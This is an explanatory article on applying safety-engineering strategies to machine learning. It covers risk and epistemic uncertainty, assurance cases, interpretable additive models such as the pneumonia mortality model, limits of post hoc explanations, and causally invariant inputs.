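# Inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards for machine learning under uncertainty

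## Risk, uncertainty and the four strategies of safety engineering

Safety engineering means designing machines, structures and industrial processes so that they do not injure people. Engineers who work on bridges, boilers, trains and nuclear reactors rely on much the same four defences. They remove the hazard from the design where they can, build in more strength than the calculations require, design the system to stop harmlessly when something breaks, and add training, inspection and warnings. These defences offer some protection even against dangers that nobody foresaw.

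In machine learning, a computer program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The resulting model is a function that might, for example, take in a chest X-ray and output the probability that it shows a tumour. Developers now build such models into medical imaging, aircraft electronics and self-driving vehicles. Training usually reduces a model's average error, which is not the same as keeping people safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, found that machine learning and safety engineering still have different methods, standards and cultures, and that people in the two fields rarely talk to each other.

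### Harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) starts from the terms harm, risk and epistemic uncertainty. A harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity for people is above some threshold. A badly chosen advertisement is unwanted but falls below the threshold. Risk is the expected severity of unwanted outcomes when their probabilities are known, calculated by multiplying each outcome's severity by its probability and adding the results. A machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing one person carries the same risk as a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing ten people, which is 0.001 expected deaths a year. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, whether of the probabilities or of what could happen at all.

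The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, its cause and its probability. The expected-cost meaning entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical sense in many fields.

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harms. Uncertainty does not itself cause injury, so including it in the definition needs a justification, which the philosopher of technology Hansson (2006) provides in the essay *Safe Design*. He distinguishes decisions under risk, such as roulette, where the player can work out the odds, from decisions under uncertainty, such as choosing between two dinner parties. Nearly all engineering decisions are made under uncertainty, even when an engineer writes down a probability. For example, drivers whose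 cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later, and no designer could have meaningfully quantified that reaction in advance.

Suppose two designs each have an estimated failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The estimate for the familiar design is based on decades of records and might be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate for the new design comes from an untested theory and might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The true probability could therefore be as high as 1 in 5,000 for the familiar design and 1 in 100 for the new one. Choosing the familiar design keeps the danger within tighter bounds, which is Hansson's reason for valuing low uncertainty.

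Regulators and standards bodies often define safety without accounting for uncertainty. The National Academies, adapting an international standard, define safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when that risk is below a level that society tolerates. This definition sets a threshold for safety, but it assumes that someone can estimate how often harm occurs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, doubts that anyone can do so for systems that contain machine-learning models, because they fail in novel ways that engineers cannot quantify as they do for conventional control systems. If Khlaaf is right, a definition based only on risk gives little guidance on these novel failures, where machine-learning engineers most need it.

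### Where the four strategies come from

Hansson's essay named four practices that recur across engineering: inherently safe design, safety factors, negative feedback (mechanisms that shut a system down when it goes out of control) and chains of independent barriers. It mentioned operator training, maintenance and incident reporting only as further examples. Two years later, *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into the four categories that machine learning researchers later adopted: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. The new scheme added a category for training and reporting and no longer listed barriers separately.

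Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen cannot have a hydrogen fire. If a designer keeps the hydrogen and adds equipment to prevent ignition, an unexpected chain of events might still produce a spark.

A safety reserve is a deliberate excess over the calculated requirement. An engineer who designs a bridge to carry twice the greatest expected load has used a safety factor of 2. When the reserve is a difference rather than a ratio, engineers call it a safety margin, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight. Hansson lists what the reserve has to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker material than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Probability theory could in principle deal with the first two, but test data often cannot show which of two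 standard probability curves describes a material's strength, because the curves nearly agree in the middle and differ greatly only at the extremes, where failures occur. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, which the calculation does not account for.

Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it fails at its task. A train with a dead man's handle stops when the driver lets go. The mechanism works whether the driver has fallen asleep or had a heart attack, so its designer did not need to list every reason a driver might let go.

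Procedural safeguards, such as operator training, audits and posted warnings, lie outside the system's core function. They depend on people following procedure.

Varshney (2016) applied the four categories to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, and the paper with Alemzadeh extended the treatment to surgical robots, self-driving cars and lending. Other works use different classifications. The *Handbook of Safety Principles* has a separate chapter on safety barriers and groups inherently safe design with safety cases under "Demonstrability". *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) organises its survey of techniques by three strategies and treats the design of interaction between people and AI as a procedural safeguard. The four categories are a convenient checklist, but nothing in the literature shows that they are complete.

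### The unsinkable ship

The Titanic's hull had sixteen watertight compartments, and the ship could float safely with four of them flooded. Its builders believed it was unsinkable and gave it lifeboats for only about half the people on board. It sank in April 1912, and 1,500 people died.

In a thought experiment by Hansson, a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates the chance of each kind of failure and combines them, gives an extremely low probability of sinking. Based on that estimate, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. The same money would save far more people elsewhere, so the analyst recommends a ship without lifeboats.

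Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse to leave out the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and the result may be a disaster. Very low probabilities are especially easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion only if they fail independently, and a single fire or maintenance mistake could disable them all. Lifeboats help even if the analyst overlooked a shared cause of failure like this.

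A defender of probabilistic analysis can keep the lifeboats too, and for a probabilistic reason. On this view the analyst's fault was to use the wrong probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. Write $p$ for the probability that the ship sinks if the analysis is sound, $q$ for the chance that the analysis is flawed, and $r$ for the probability that the ship sinks if it is flawed. Then

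$$P(\text{the ship sinks}) = (1-q)\,p + q\,r.$$

The analyst has supplied only $p$, which we take to be one in a billion. For the rest, we use the illustrative values from Ord and colleagues: a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a critical flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The last term is then one in a million, which makes the ship about a thousand times likelier to sink than the analysis implied. Because the cost per life saved falls as the probability of sinking rises, it drops from 1,000 million dollars to roughly one million, and the boats begin to look like a reasonable purchase.

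A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

This is a good answer, but it depends on numbers nobody can measure. If the chance of sinking given a flawed analysis is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the cost per life goes back up to about 90 million dollars and the verdict may change. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values cannot be obtained, and that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson says nearly the same of calculations meant to correct for their own possible error.

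A weakness of Hansson's position is that it doesn't say how much protection is enough. The possibility that a calculation is wrong is an argument for lifeboats, but it is equally an argument for a second set of lifeboats and an escort ship. Deciding where to stop requires comparing costs and likelihoods, however roughly. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, while safety factors deal with dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. Structural engineers already work this way. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, observes that a Bayesian analysis, which expresses every doubt as a probability, should in principle cover all the uncertainties, but that practitioners still use other safety concepts alongside it.

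### What minimising average error leaves out

The standard method of machine learning also produces a number that holds only under assumptions. Let $x$ stand for the inputs of a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and $y$ for the correct answer. A model $h$ turns $x$ into a prediction $h(x)$, and a loss function $L$ measures how far the prediction is from $y$. If $f(x,y)$ is the probability density of the cases, the expected loss of the model is

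$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)] = \int\!\!\int L(h(x),y)\, f(x,y)\, dy\, dx.$$

Statisticians call $R(h)$ the risk. It matches risk in the safety engineer's sense only if $L$ measures harm to people, which it usually does not. For example, a loss that only counts mistakes gives a missed tumour the same weight as a false alarm.

Nobody knows $f$. Developers have a training set of $m$ examples, and they compute the average loss on those, the empirical risk:

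$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1),y_1) + L(h(x_2),y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m}.$$

If a model makes 30 mistakes on 1,000 X-rays and each mistake has a loss of 1, its empirical risk, or average loss, is 0.03. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the smallest empirical risk from some family of models. The mathematical justification is that the empirical risk approaches the true risk as $m$ grows, provided the examples are independent draws from $f$ and the family is not too complex. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept this but identify three sources of safety problems that it does not address.

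The training examples may come from a different distribution than the data the model is used on, a problem called distribution shift. Training data for surgical robots, for example, often come from well-trained surgeons performing elementary suturing, but a real operation involves much more. Statisticians can correct for a shift if they know its form. If they don't know what distribution the new cases will come from, they can't make that correction, and a low empirical risk on the training data may not mean that the robot will perform well in real operations.

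Even a training set from the right distribution can have large regions with almost no data. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered this when predicting which IBM employees would resign. A data set might contain one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar. The model still makes a prediction for that person, but it relies mostly on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for certain shapes of rule, and hardly at all on evidence. If 1 case in 10,000 falls in such a region and the model gets every one wrong, the average error rises by only 0.0001, so the problem is easy to miss in the average. For images, these regions are hard even to identify because, as the National Academies note, every picture is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

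A model may also be used on only a few cases. The expected loss is a long-run average, so it can be a poor guide to the results at a clinic with a handful of patients. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 1 percent and its errors are independent. Over a million cases, the observed rate will almost certainly lie between 0.97 and 1.03 percent. Over 20 patients, however, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one error, which would make the observed rate 5 percent or more. Varshney concludes that for such uses the largest error matters more than the average.

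Varshney separates Type A applications, such as diagnosis and sentencing, where errors are grave and data often scarce, from Type B applications, such as choosing which news story to show, where errors are minor and data plentiful. Minimizing average error is sensible for Type B. The division holds only if one considers just immediate harm, as Varshney and Alemzadeh explicitly do. They set aside the possibility that years of skewed job advertisements leave someone poorer.

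Better accuracy alone will not close the gap. The National Academies compare an error rate of 5 percent, an excellent result on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers can require of critical subsystems. One response is to narrow the conditions of use. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which its maker intends it to work, such as dry motorways in daylight for a vehicle. The maker can then gather data and run tests for those conditions and rule out use in any others. This reduces uncertainty but does not eliminate it, because the vehicle could still meet something absent from its training data, such as a mattress on the road.

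### The anatomy of an assurance case

Engineers who have put several defences in place still need to show others that the system is safe enough. They do this with an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Safety cases have long been used in nuclear power and aviation, and they now matter for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains that the draft also required manufacturers to define the operational design domain, monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

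Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, use an example small enough to take apart. It concerns a small drone, and the claim is that the battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight. With some invented figures, the case could run as follows. The context is a 20-minute flight in light wind. The evidence is a battery monitor that reads 90 percent before take-off, together with logs in which comparable flights used at most 60 percent. The argument is the step that connects evidence to claim: the drone starts with half as much charge again as any such flight has needed. (That is a safety factor of 1.5.)

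A defeater is a reason why the claim might be false or the evidence insufficient. Gohar and colleagues give the example "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated," in which case the reported 90 percent charge may really be 50 percent. A recent calibration certificate would refute this defeater. Without one, the engineers must change the drone or the argument. Until they resolve the defeater, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) would treat the claim, and every claim that rests on it, as unsupported. Machine learning adds other defeaters. If the drone's operators judge the wind with a learned model, the safety case fails if the training data left out the gusts around tall buildings, which is an example of distribution shift.

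Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing such arguments. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out the symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A circle refers to a piece of evidence. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which here means a step of reasoning, not one of the four strategies of safety engineering. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows link a claim to its context or to an assumption.

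In the drone's diagram, the claim about the flight sits at the top. Below it, a parallelogram describes the comparison of charge with need and leads to two smaller claims, that the battery holds 90 percent and that the flight will use no more than 60. The monitor reading and the flight logs sit in circles underneath. The analyst draws the defeater with a dashed arrow, which should point at the link from the reading to the charge, because the monitor did show 90 percent and the doubt is about whether the battery holds that much. If the defeater succeeds, the analyst puts a cross over the link.

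SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument does not make it true. The drawing helps because a reviewer can see which step to dispute. Learned models make these disputes harder. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that the classical safety case assumes a system built to a precise specification, whereas developers discover what a large model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may update the model after approval. AMLAS, a method from York for assuring machine-learning components, is one attempt to adapt the safety case.

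### The four strategies in machine learning

Some safety engineering strategies carry over to machine learning better than others. The reject option, where a model declines to predict when it is too uncertain, is close to a dead man's handle. Inherently safe design fits less well, because removing hydrogen removes the fire hazard, while a model that people can read only gives them the chance to find and remove a dangerous rule. Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design, and *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) described the goal as still far off and focused on safe fail and safety margins. The machine-learning versions of the strategies described below largely follow Varshney and Alemzadeh.

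| Strategy | Physical example | Form in machine learning | Lack of knowledge it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can read; inputs restricted to causes of the outcome | Quirks in the training data that will not hold in use |
| Safety reserve | A bridge designed for twice its greatest load | Training that limits the worst-case error, not only the average; limits on how much more harm one group may bear than another | How far the cases in use will differ from the training data |
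| Safe fail | A dead man's handle on a train | A reject option; escalation to a person; an automatic stop or backup when there is no time to ask | Whether the model can be trusted on an unusual input |
| Procedural safeguard | Operator training | Software that warns users about mistakes in setting up a model; open code and data for public audit; incident reporting | Hazards that the designers missed and errors by the people who run the system |

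## Interpretable models: finding a harmful rule before it is used

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read and check. Varshney and Alemzadeh classify using such models as inherently safe design, along with choosing inputs that cause the outcome. Developers restrict the model to a readable form, such as a short list of if-then rules or a sum of simple curves. After training, subject experts inspect each rule and delete or correct the dangerous ones. Developers then deploy the same model the experts inspected.

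### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

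A less accurate program that learned readable rules produced a strange one: patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent them home.

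The team was sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have fixed them for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but nobody could tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk in the data. The team chose logistic regression instead, because it could correct the asthma rule there by changing one number.

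Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are facts about the patient, such as age and temperature, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each shape function $f_j$ is a curve that the training program fits to the data. It can bend in any way but depends on only one input, so a doctor can read it from a graph. The right-hand side is the patient's risk score, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. For other kinds of prediction, a different function of the expected outcome replaces the log odds on the left.

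For an 86-year-old with asthma, the model starts from a baseline score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk, and adds 0.35 for age. If the asthma term is −0.4 (an invented figure) and the other terms are zero, the total is −2.25, a risk of 9.5 percent. The predicted risk rises to 13.6 percent if doctors delete the asthma term, and to 19 percent if they change it to +0.4. Deletion only stops asthma from falsely lowering the predicted risk. Doctors would have to use medical judgement to arrive at +0.4, because the records contain little information about asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment.

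The full model had 56 terms. Ten of these covered pairs of inputs, and doctors can read them as heat maps. The model's graphs showed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 because the records contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

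Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, believes that the old neural network had also learned the chest-pain pattern. The rule-learning program had not learned it, so nobody saw it. If the team had used the readable rules to repair the network, they would have corrected the asthma pattern but not the chest-pain one. This is why people need to inspect the same model they deploy.

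Caruana adds that the asthma rule is right for some purposes. For example, an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current treatment should keep it. He also warns against dropping asthma from the data before training, because the model could still learn much of the same effect from related inputs, such as wheezing, and reviewers would have no asthma graph to correct.

### Patterns that expire and patterns that treatment creates

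The IBM model of staff resignations relied partly on a pattern that was true in its data but would not hold in future. Its developers used C5.0, a program that learns decision trees and can rewrite them as if-then rules, to predict who would resign within six months. Some of the predictive inputs concerned employees who had joined when IBM bought their company and whose contracts required them to stay for a fixed time. Varshney and Alemzadeh attribute the discovery of this problem to the readable rules. An ordinary accuracy test on records from the same period would probably have missed it, since the same contracts would have shaped those records.

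Once reviewers find a bad rule, they need a way to change it. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors edit the curves of an additive model. One physician used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, trained on data from a hospital with 26,564 child patients. The risk curve dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine would work before treating for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were, and said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

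GAM Changer shows how each edit changes accuracy, overall and for subgroups such as girls, and keeps a log so that users can reverse an edit. The accuracy figures are a limited check because they come from the same records that contain the treatment effect. A medically sound edit can therefore lower the measured accuracy.

### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Many developers keep an opaque model and explain its predictions afterwards. SHAP, a popular method, divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, of whom 34 used such "post hoc" methods and nine relied on interpretable models alone.

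Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count post hoc explanation as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so if the original is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90 percent of cases could miss a harmful rule that applies in the other 10 percent.

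Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction can misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the US data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, even though the model never uses race. A reviewer relying on that explanation would look for a rule about race and might miss the rule the model uses.

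An imperfect explanation can still expose a hazard. Rudin thinks that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed that a neural network for chest X-rays relied on the word "portable", which marked the type of X-ray machine. But finding one harmful rule this way is no evidence that the model contains no others, as an inherently safe design requires.

Another reply is that developers can test whether to trust an explanation. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes training an additive model on the same data. If it easily matches the opaque model's accuracy, SHAP explanations for that data are generally trustworthy. This test is useful, but developers could usually deploy an additive model that passes it instead of the opaque one. If the additive model is less accurate, they have reason to doubt the explanation, and the paper describes the accuracy gap in image and language tasks as extremely large.

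Unhelpful explanations can also do damage. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied an image classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. One experiment, on telling huskies from wolves, had 242 participants. When the explanations were uninformative, people made worse predictions than those who had received no explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP but still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

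### Whether readers notice the errors

Readable models also pose a problem for the people who read them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

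| Experiment | People recruited | What was distinctive | Correction of the overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People who saw the formula corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | People who saw the formula corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people received a warning that the apartment was unusual | People who saw the formula corrected less, but not if they received the warning |

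Seeing the formula did help in one respect, since people who saw one with only two inputs were the best at predicting the model's output in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, and the effect of the warning fits that explanation.

These results are evidence against showing users a model's formula and expecting them to catch its mistakes case by case. They are weaker evidence against inspection before deployment, because the participants were laypeople judging single apartments, whereas the doctors in the pneumonia case reviewed the rules themselves. The researchers designed the overpriced apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, and inspection relies on the same kind of reading.

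*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing inspection. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital reviewed eight graphs from a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. The researchers had chosen four that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors judged 83 percent of yes-or-no statements about the graphs correctly, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. They typically felt certain of their reading, but they disagreed about which graphs contradicted medical knowledge and should be left out of the model. A hospital that relies on such a review therefore needs several reviewers and a way to settle their disagreements. It also needs more time than this study took, because the full model had 68 graphs.

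### The price in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tabular data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Developers often cite this trade-off to defend opaque models. Rudin argues that many different models are usually almost equally accurate on a limited data set, and that at least one of them is probably readable. In one comparison, a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors.

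The AUC figures from Caruana and colleagues support Rudin. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Form | Pneumonia deaths | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Readable | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Readable | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Readable | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | Opaque | 0.846 | 0.767 |
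| Boosted trees | Opaque | 0.849 | 0.784 |

More recent work agrees. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, as competitive on tabular data.

The additive form hardly reduced the readmission model's accuracy, but the model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to inspect fully. Caruana and colleagues discussed only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Reading six terms can explain one prediction, but it can't rule out a harmful rule among the thousands of others.

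Making a model small enough to review can reduce its performance. With 714 inputs, Hegselmann and colleagues' additive model had an AUC of 0.872, about the same as a neural network's 0.870. The smaller version they prepared for doctors, with 34 inputs and 34 pairs, scored 0.850. The uncertainty ranges of the two additive models overlap, so the true loss may be smaller. A loss of about 0.02 may be worth accepting if the review removes a rule like the one about asthma.

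Images are harder, because a curve for a single pixel tells a reader nothing useful. Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the layers that compute the similarity can't be read as a list of rules. The network might match two X-rays because they carry the same printed label, and a reviewer would have to discover that by looking at examples.

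### Reading the neurons of a network

Some researchers try to interpret opaque neural networks directly, by examining the network in use rather than a second model that imitates it. Part of Rudin's objection therefore does not apply to their work. But *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* noted that nobody had shown such methods to be complete enough to trace a network's behaviour back to its design requirements. It also noted that designers used them mainly to improve networks, not to support safety assessments.

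A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the original network's activity as a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic used this method to extract millions of features from its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

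Features give reviewers better parts to inspect, but not a list of rules. Part of Rudin's objection still applies, because the autoencoder reproduces the original network's activity only approximately and may leave out a harmful rule. More importantly, later neurons in a network combine the outputs of earlier ones, so a rule such as "asthma lowers risk" could arise from many neurons or features that each look harmless. An additive model only sums its terms, so someone who has read every term has read the whole model. Reading a network's neurons and features can help reviewers find a harmful rule, but it does not yet support a claim that they have found them all.

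### The assurance claim and its main defeater

For the pneumonia model, an assurance case could include the claim that no rule in the deployed model lowers patients' predicted risk merely because hospitals used to treat such patients intensively. The evidence would be the graphs of all 56 terms, the doctors' decisions about each one, the log of edits, and a check that the deployed file is identical to the reviewed one. This claim is much narrower than "the model is safe", since a model without any such rule can still make ordinary errors.

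The main weakness of this approach is that correlated inputs can hide a harmful rule. Suppose exactly the patients with asthma also wheeze in the training data. The training program could then assign −0.4 to asthma and nothing to wheezing, or −0.2 to each, or +0.2 to asthma and −0.6 to wheezing. Each patient in the data would get the same score in all three cases. A reviewer who deletes the asthma term in the second case leaves half of the false reduction in risk in place. In the third case, the asthma graph looks medically sound, so the reviewer may approve it.

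Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the general form of the problem. Suppose that some function $h_i$ of one input is nearly equal to a sum of functions of the other inputs:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j).$$

Then, for any number $\Delta$, a developer can add $\Delta h_i$ to the curve $f_i$ and subtract $\Delta h_j$ from each of the other curves $f_j$, and the predictions will hardly change. In a simulation with seven inputs, only three of which affected the outcome directly, Zhang and colleagues trained one additive model on those three and another with one of them swapped for a correlated input. The average test errors were 0.528 and 0.539, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs, so accuracy alone could hardly show which model had the right inputs. They advise caution in calling such models suitable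 for safety-critical uses. Rudin hopes to find a readable model among the many that predict equally well, but because there are so many, any single set of graphs is an unreliable account of the world.

Despite the defeater, the graphs still give the exact contribution of each input to each score, and the contributions still add up to the prediction. But a graph that looks right does not establish that the model treats asthma correctly. To check this, reviewers can compare the total scores of asthmatic patients with those of otherwise similar patients after the edit. If the model still rates the asthmatic patients as safer, another term probably still encodes the rule. Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving experts several equally accurate models to compare, which would reveal an effect that moves from one input to another. The comparison of total scores works only for groups that someone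 thinks to check, and the team in the 1990s did not know to check patients with chest pain.

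## Causal inputs and designs shaped by hazard analysis

Reviewers can check a readable model for harmful rules after training. Before training, developers can also withhold inputs that do not cause the outcome, so the model cannot use them directly. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend both approaches. They accept that the restricted model may score lower on standard tests, but argue that it is safer because there is less uncertainty.

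### Two hospitals

Suppose a model predicts chronic lung disease from whether a patient is a long-term smoker and whether staff took the chest X-ray with a portable machine. Smoking causes the disease and the machine does not, but hospital A uses the machine mostly for patients too ill to walk to the X-ray room.

In this invented example, half the patients at each hospital smoke, and 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers have the disease, so half of all patients are ill. Hospital A uses the portable machine for 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of the others. Hospital B uses it mainly for routine check-ups, so it is used there for 40 percent of ill patients and 60 percent of the others. Developers train three models at hospital A and then test them at both hospitals.

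| Inputs | Accuracy at hospital A | Accuracy at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 80% | 80% |
| Type of machine | 90% | 40% |
| Both | 90% | 40% |

The model with both inputs does no better than the one that uses only the machine. At hospital A, smoking makes the odds of disease 4 to 1, while a portable X-ray makes them 9 to 1, so the most accurate rule uses the machine whenever the two disagree. As with IBM's model of staff resignations, testing on more records from the same source would not reveal the problem.

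The link between smoking and disease depends on what smoke does to lungs, which is the same in both hospitals, while the link between the machine and disease depends on staff habits, which can vary. Causal theory formalizes this with a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. A change of hospital may alter the equation for the machine without changing the equation for the disease.

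### Looking for relations that stay the same

Write $X_S$ for a chosen set of inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. The set is invariant between hospitals A and B if

$$P_A(Y \mid X_S) = P_B(Y \mid X_S),$$

meaning that patients with the same values of those inputs have the same chance of disease at both hospitals. Developers can look for such a set by drawing a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and marking the variables whose equations they expect to change.

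Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in populations with different skin tones, so a model for a new population should leave it out, but the other may be safe to keep. If no unrecorded factor influences more than one variable, the largest safe set of inputs excludes only the effects of the outcome whose equations change between populations and any variables downstream of those effects. A developer who knows the causal diagram can therefore keep many inputs that do not cause the outcome.

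The causal diagram is hard to know because somebody has to judge which arrows exist, which equations will change, and whether an unrecorded factor influences both an input and the outcome. Kostin and colleagues note that no amount of data from the original setting can establish that a set of inputs will remain invariant in a new one.

Invariant causal prediction instead tries to find the causes from data. It needs records from several environments, such as different hospitals. For each possible set of inputs, it tests whether their relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. It then returns only the inputs that appear in every set that passed.

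At hospitals A and B, the set containing only smoking passes, and both sets containing the machine fail. The empty set also passes, because half the patients are ill at both hospitals. The two passing sets share no inputs, so the method returns none. If 80 percent of hospital B's patients smoked, 68 percent of its patients would be ill, so the empty set would fail and the method would correctly return smoking. Kostin and colleagues report that the method often returns no inputs in practice, for instance because the environments are too alike.

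The method also assumes that the equation for the outcome never changes, even in places the developers have not seen. It is slow because it searches through sets of inputs, and 20 inputs form more than a million sets. Invariant risk minimisation, a later method, avoids this search by training a model to build a summary of the inputs that has a stable relation to the outcome.

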